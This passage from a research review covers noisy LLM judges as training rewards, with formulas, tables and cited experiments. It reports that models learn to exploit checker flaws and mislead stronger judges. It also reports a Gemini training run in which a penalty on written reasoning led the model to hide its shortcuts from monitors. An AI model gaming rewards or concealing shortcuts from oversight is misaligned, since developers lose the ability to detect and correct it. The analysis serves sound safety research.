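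The usual form of GRPO offers one explanation for the gap between 16.0 and 14.6, because it also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The average difference between a right and a wrong answer then becomes:

(1 − r − f) / √(q(1 − q))

Suppose 15% of the attempts are right. With r = 60% and f = 10%, this difference is 0.85. With r = 10% and f = 60%, it is 0.63, although the index is 0.3 in both cases. When most attempts are wrong, false acceptances add more noise than false rejections because they reward many of the wrong attempts.

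Other experiments in the survey show large differences between models. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which gives an index of 0.2, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of the questions reversed, although an index of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random errors caused losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points. They trained for a fixed number of passes with a penalty for moving far from the starting model, and Rad and colleagues' theory predicts a lower final accuracy under such a penalty.

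The evidence that random noise is harmless also relies heavily on one family of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model. Some Qwen models improve on older mathematics tests even when trained with random rewards, possibly because they saw the problems in earlier training.

### Correcting the reward

A trainer who knows r and f can apply the score correction to every reward by replacing the reward with (reward − f) / (1 − r − f). With judge B, an accepted answer would then earn +1.19 and a rejected one −3.57. The corrected rewards average 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, as they should, but individual rewards vary widely. The correction has to come after GRPO compares the answers within a group, because that comparison would cancel any earlier shift or rescaling.

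Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues developed a variant that needs only the false rejection rate. They estimated this rate during training by sending about 10% of the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected to a small model. When the checker's false rejections depended on the answer's format, the variant raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With a real checker's errors, it raised the score by only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

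These corrections assume that every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted. When another group trained a model on wrong reference answers that matched its own mistakes, Cai and colleagues' variant failed even when given the true error rates.

### Wrong answers that training seeks out

Suppose judge A always accepts answers with an irrelevant feature, such as a certain style of opening. If only one wrong answer in a thousand has that feature, this flaw hardly affects the measured f of 30%. In training, though, an answer with the feature gets a reward of 1, while a right answer without it gets 0.95 on average. The generator can therefore get more reward by adopting the feature than by solving the problem.

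The table shows what would happen if answers with the feature were always wrong and the other answers stayed 60% accurate. The last column applies the correction with the old error rates.

| Answers with the feature | True accuracy | Accepted by judge A | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.0% | 69.0% | 60.0% |
| 50% | 30.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| 90% | 6.0% | 96.9% | 102.9% |

A corrected score above 100% is at least a sign that something has changed. At 84%, nothing looks wrong.

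Egashira and colleagues created this situation on purpose in simple arithmetic tasks, as Gupta and Joshi describe. When the checker accepted one irrelevant feature, accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker made no errors. With another feature, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When the checker accepted a feature only half the time, the model did not exploit it, because the extra reward was too small. The loss in accuracy depended on how much the feature raised the reward. It also depended on how often the model already produced the feature, because a model can't learn to exploit a weakness it never encounters.

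Judges with natural weaknesses fail in the same way. In one experiment, 94% of the model's outputs became the same stock phrase. In another, five of ten otherwise identical mathematics training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers, so a single successful run is weak evidence that a judge is safe to train on.

False acceptances do not always become more common during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied rewards from code tests that let some wrong programs pass. It found that the share of such programs stayed flat in two sets of training runs and fell in the third. Yet faulty code kept earning rewards on particular tasks. In one run, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that an inspection before training could have identified.

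The survey also has evidence that a judge can get worse during training. When a weak judge scored medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend. But when other judges compared the answers without the marking scheme, on 78.4% of the prompts they preferred the model from before training. A more accurate judge applies the criteria better, but it cannot make up for using the wrong criteria.

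Occasional use of a trusted checker helps only partly. Egashira and colleagues found that using one at every tenth step could turn a permanent stall into a delay. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the rewarded feature.

### Judges that reason as trainers

A judge that works through an answer before grading it should be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on tasks without a checkable answer in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained some models with judges that reason first and others with judges that don't, then graded the results with a stronger "gold" judge.

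Models trained with non-reasoning judges learned to exploit them, whatever the judge's size. Models trained with reasoning judges scored well with the gold judge too, but Gupta and Joshi report that these models had learned to write answers that misled it as well, and reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative writing test.

The better trainer thus made the problem harder to detect. Comparing a training judge with a stronger judge reveals exploitation only if the two have different weaknesses. If training raises the false acceptance rate of both judges, their scores agree but are wrong. Using many judges may not solve this, since another study in the survey estimated that nine frontier judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

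### Why more accurate judgements did not always train better models

Zhang and colleagues, who tested revision on medical and scientific questions with fixed generators, also compared ways of using a judge in training. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO, using eight answers per question. The judge, either Qwen2.5-3B or the larger GPT-OSS-20B, assessed each criterion in the marking scheme, and the weighted total became the reward. GPT-OSS-120B then graded the trained models on four test sets, two medical and two scientific, for 16 comparisons.

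Zhang and colleagues first compared true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with scores from 0 to 10. Training with scores produced the better model in 10 of the 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. But GPT-OSS-20B's scores were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four settings where they measured accuracy.

Their explanation is that scores leave fewer ties. If all eight answers get the same reward, GRPO gets no training signal from them, even if the judge was right about every one. When six of the eight earn 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0, 15 of the 28 pairs are tied. Scoring one answer 7 and another 8 provides a difference to train on, even if both scores are a little off.

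The second comparison varied where the judge writes its critique. Giving the verdict before the critique was best, or tied for best, in 12 of 16 settings, including all eight with the small judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a false critique and then follow it in the verdict. The critiques were brief explanations, so this result is not evidence against letting a judge reason at length.

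The figures for Qwen3-1.7B trained on science questions with the small judge show that ties cannot explain this second result. The last two columns are scores out of 100.

| Judge's output | Tied pairs | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique, then true or false | 26.3% | 55.8 | 51.6 |
| True or false, then critique | 33.6% | 57.2 | 52.8 |
| True or false only | 38.5% | 55.3 | 51.6 |
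| Critique and score from 0 to 10 | Below 26.3% | 55.5 | 50.5 |
| Critiques and verdicts on all criteria in one call | 63.6% | 54.7 | 49.4 |

Putting the verdict before the critique produced more ties than the reverse order, but it trained a better model. Using scores produced the fewest ties but did not improve the result. Only judging all criteria in a single call fit the simple pattern of more ties leading to worse results, with many more ties and the worst results. The single call also made the small judge more willing to accept, which raises f.

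A judge's accuracy averages over two kinds of error, accepting criteria that an answer fails and rejecting criteria that it meets, and training can respond to them differently. Putting the verdict first made the judges accept more of the criteria that an answer met, but also more of those it did not. Zhang and colleagues also measured accuracy on a fixed set of answers, which cannot show how a judge will treat the answers that training later produces.

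Many of the differences in these results are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The accuracy labels came from a majority vote of three stronger models. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, also graded the trained models, so a mistake typical of that model could affect both the labels and the grades.

Gupta and Joshi found the same mismatch elsewhere. A math-answer checker that was far more accurate than a rule-based one improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. They also cite a case in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left a model worse than before, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If right and wrong answers were equally common, 81% accuracy would give a Youden's index of 0.62, which should only have slowed learning. So either the answers were less evenly split or the errors were not random.

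### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of shortcuts, meaning ways to earn the reward without doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts openly 61% less, but it did not take fewer. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

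According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the run was small and not part of any released model. The 61% refers to the frequency of words related to shortcuts. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves increased by 26%.

For a monitor that reads only the reasoning, an unmentioned shortcut is a false acceptance, so f rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Suppose the model took shortcuts in 10% of its answers at first and 12.6% at the end, a rise of 26%. A monitor that caught every mentioned shortcut would have found them in 8.9% of answers at first and 8.0% at the end, showing a modest improvement even though shortcuts had become more common.

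In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run, though the evidence is one small run and one comparison. Google cites this case as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

### One checker for training and another for developers

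OpenAI's Codex team argues that the checker used to train a code generator should be sensitive, while the reviewer that developers see should be precise. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the training checker can also use extra information about the task, so it doesn't have to infer what the developer wanted. A deployed reviewer has to work with vague requests and differing conventions.

To test this against the formula, compare judge A with a strict judge that has the opposite error rates, r = 30% and f = 5%. Both have an index of 0.65. Now suppose they review 100 code changes, of which 10 are faulty:

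| | Faulty changes flagged | Sound changes flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 7 | 4.5 | 61% |
| Strict judge | 9.5 | 27 | 26% |

A developer would probably prefer judge A, unless a missed fault is very harmful. The formula therefore supports the second half of OpenAI's argument, since two judges with the same index can waste very different amounts of a developer's time.

It supports the first half only under some conditions. In the simplest form of GRPO, the two judges give equally strong signals on average, because false rejections and false acceptances lower the index by the same amount. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the signals differ. If 10% of the attempts are right, the scaled rewards for right and wrong answers differ by an average of 2.04 with the strict judge and 1.35 with judge A. If 90% are right, the two figures are reversed. Strictness therefore helps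 most on hard problems, where the generator usually fails.

The stronger reason for strictness, which the formula doesn't capture, is that a model can learn to exploit false acceptances. Rewarding a wrong answer can train the model to produce more of the same kind, whereas a false rejection withholds the reward for a correct answer.

But a training checker can also be too strict. In Jin and Chen's tests on MBPP, asking GPT-4o for an explanation and a fix made it reject most correct programs, which lowered its index from about 0.60 to about 0.12. If those verdicts were used as a reward, they would lose most of their signal, and false acceptances would fall only very slightly.

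Trębacz and colleagues give another reason to separate the two roles. A generator trained too hard to satisfy an oversensitive checker may write cautious or stylized code that frustrates people. They do not report a training run that compares the two settings, so the case rests on their reasoning and experience. Their generator and reviewer are the same underlying model, and they watch for signs that it is learning to get around its own checks. They mainly track how often the reviewer's comments lead to changes, which would not reveal a fault that the reviewer had stopped reporting.
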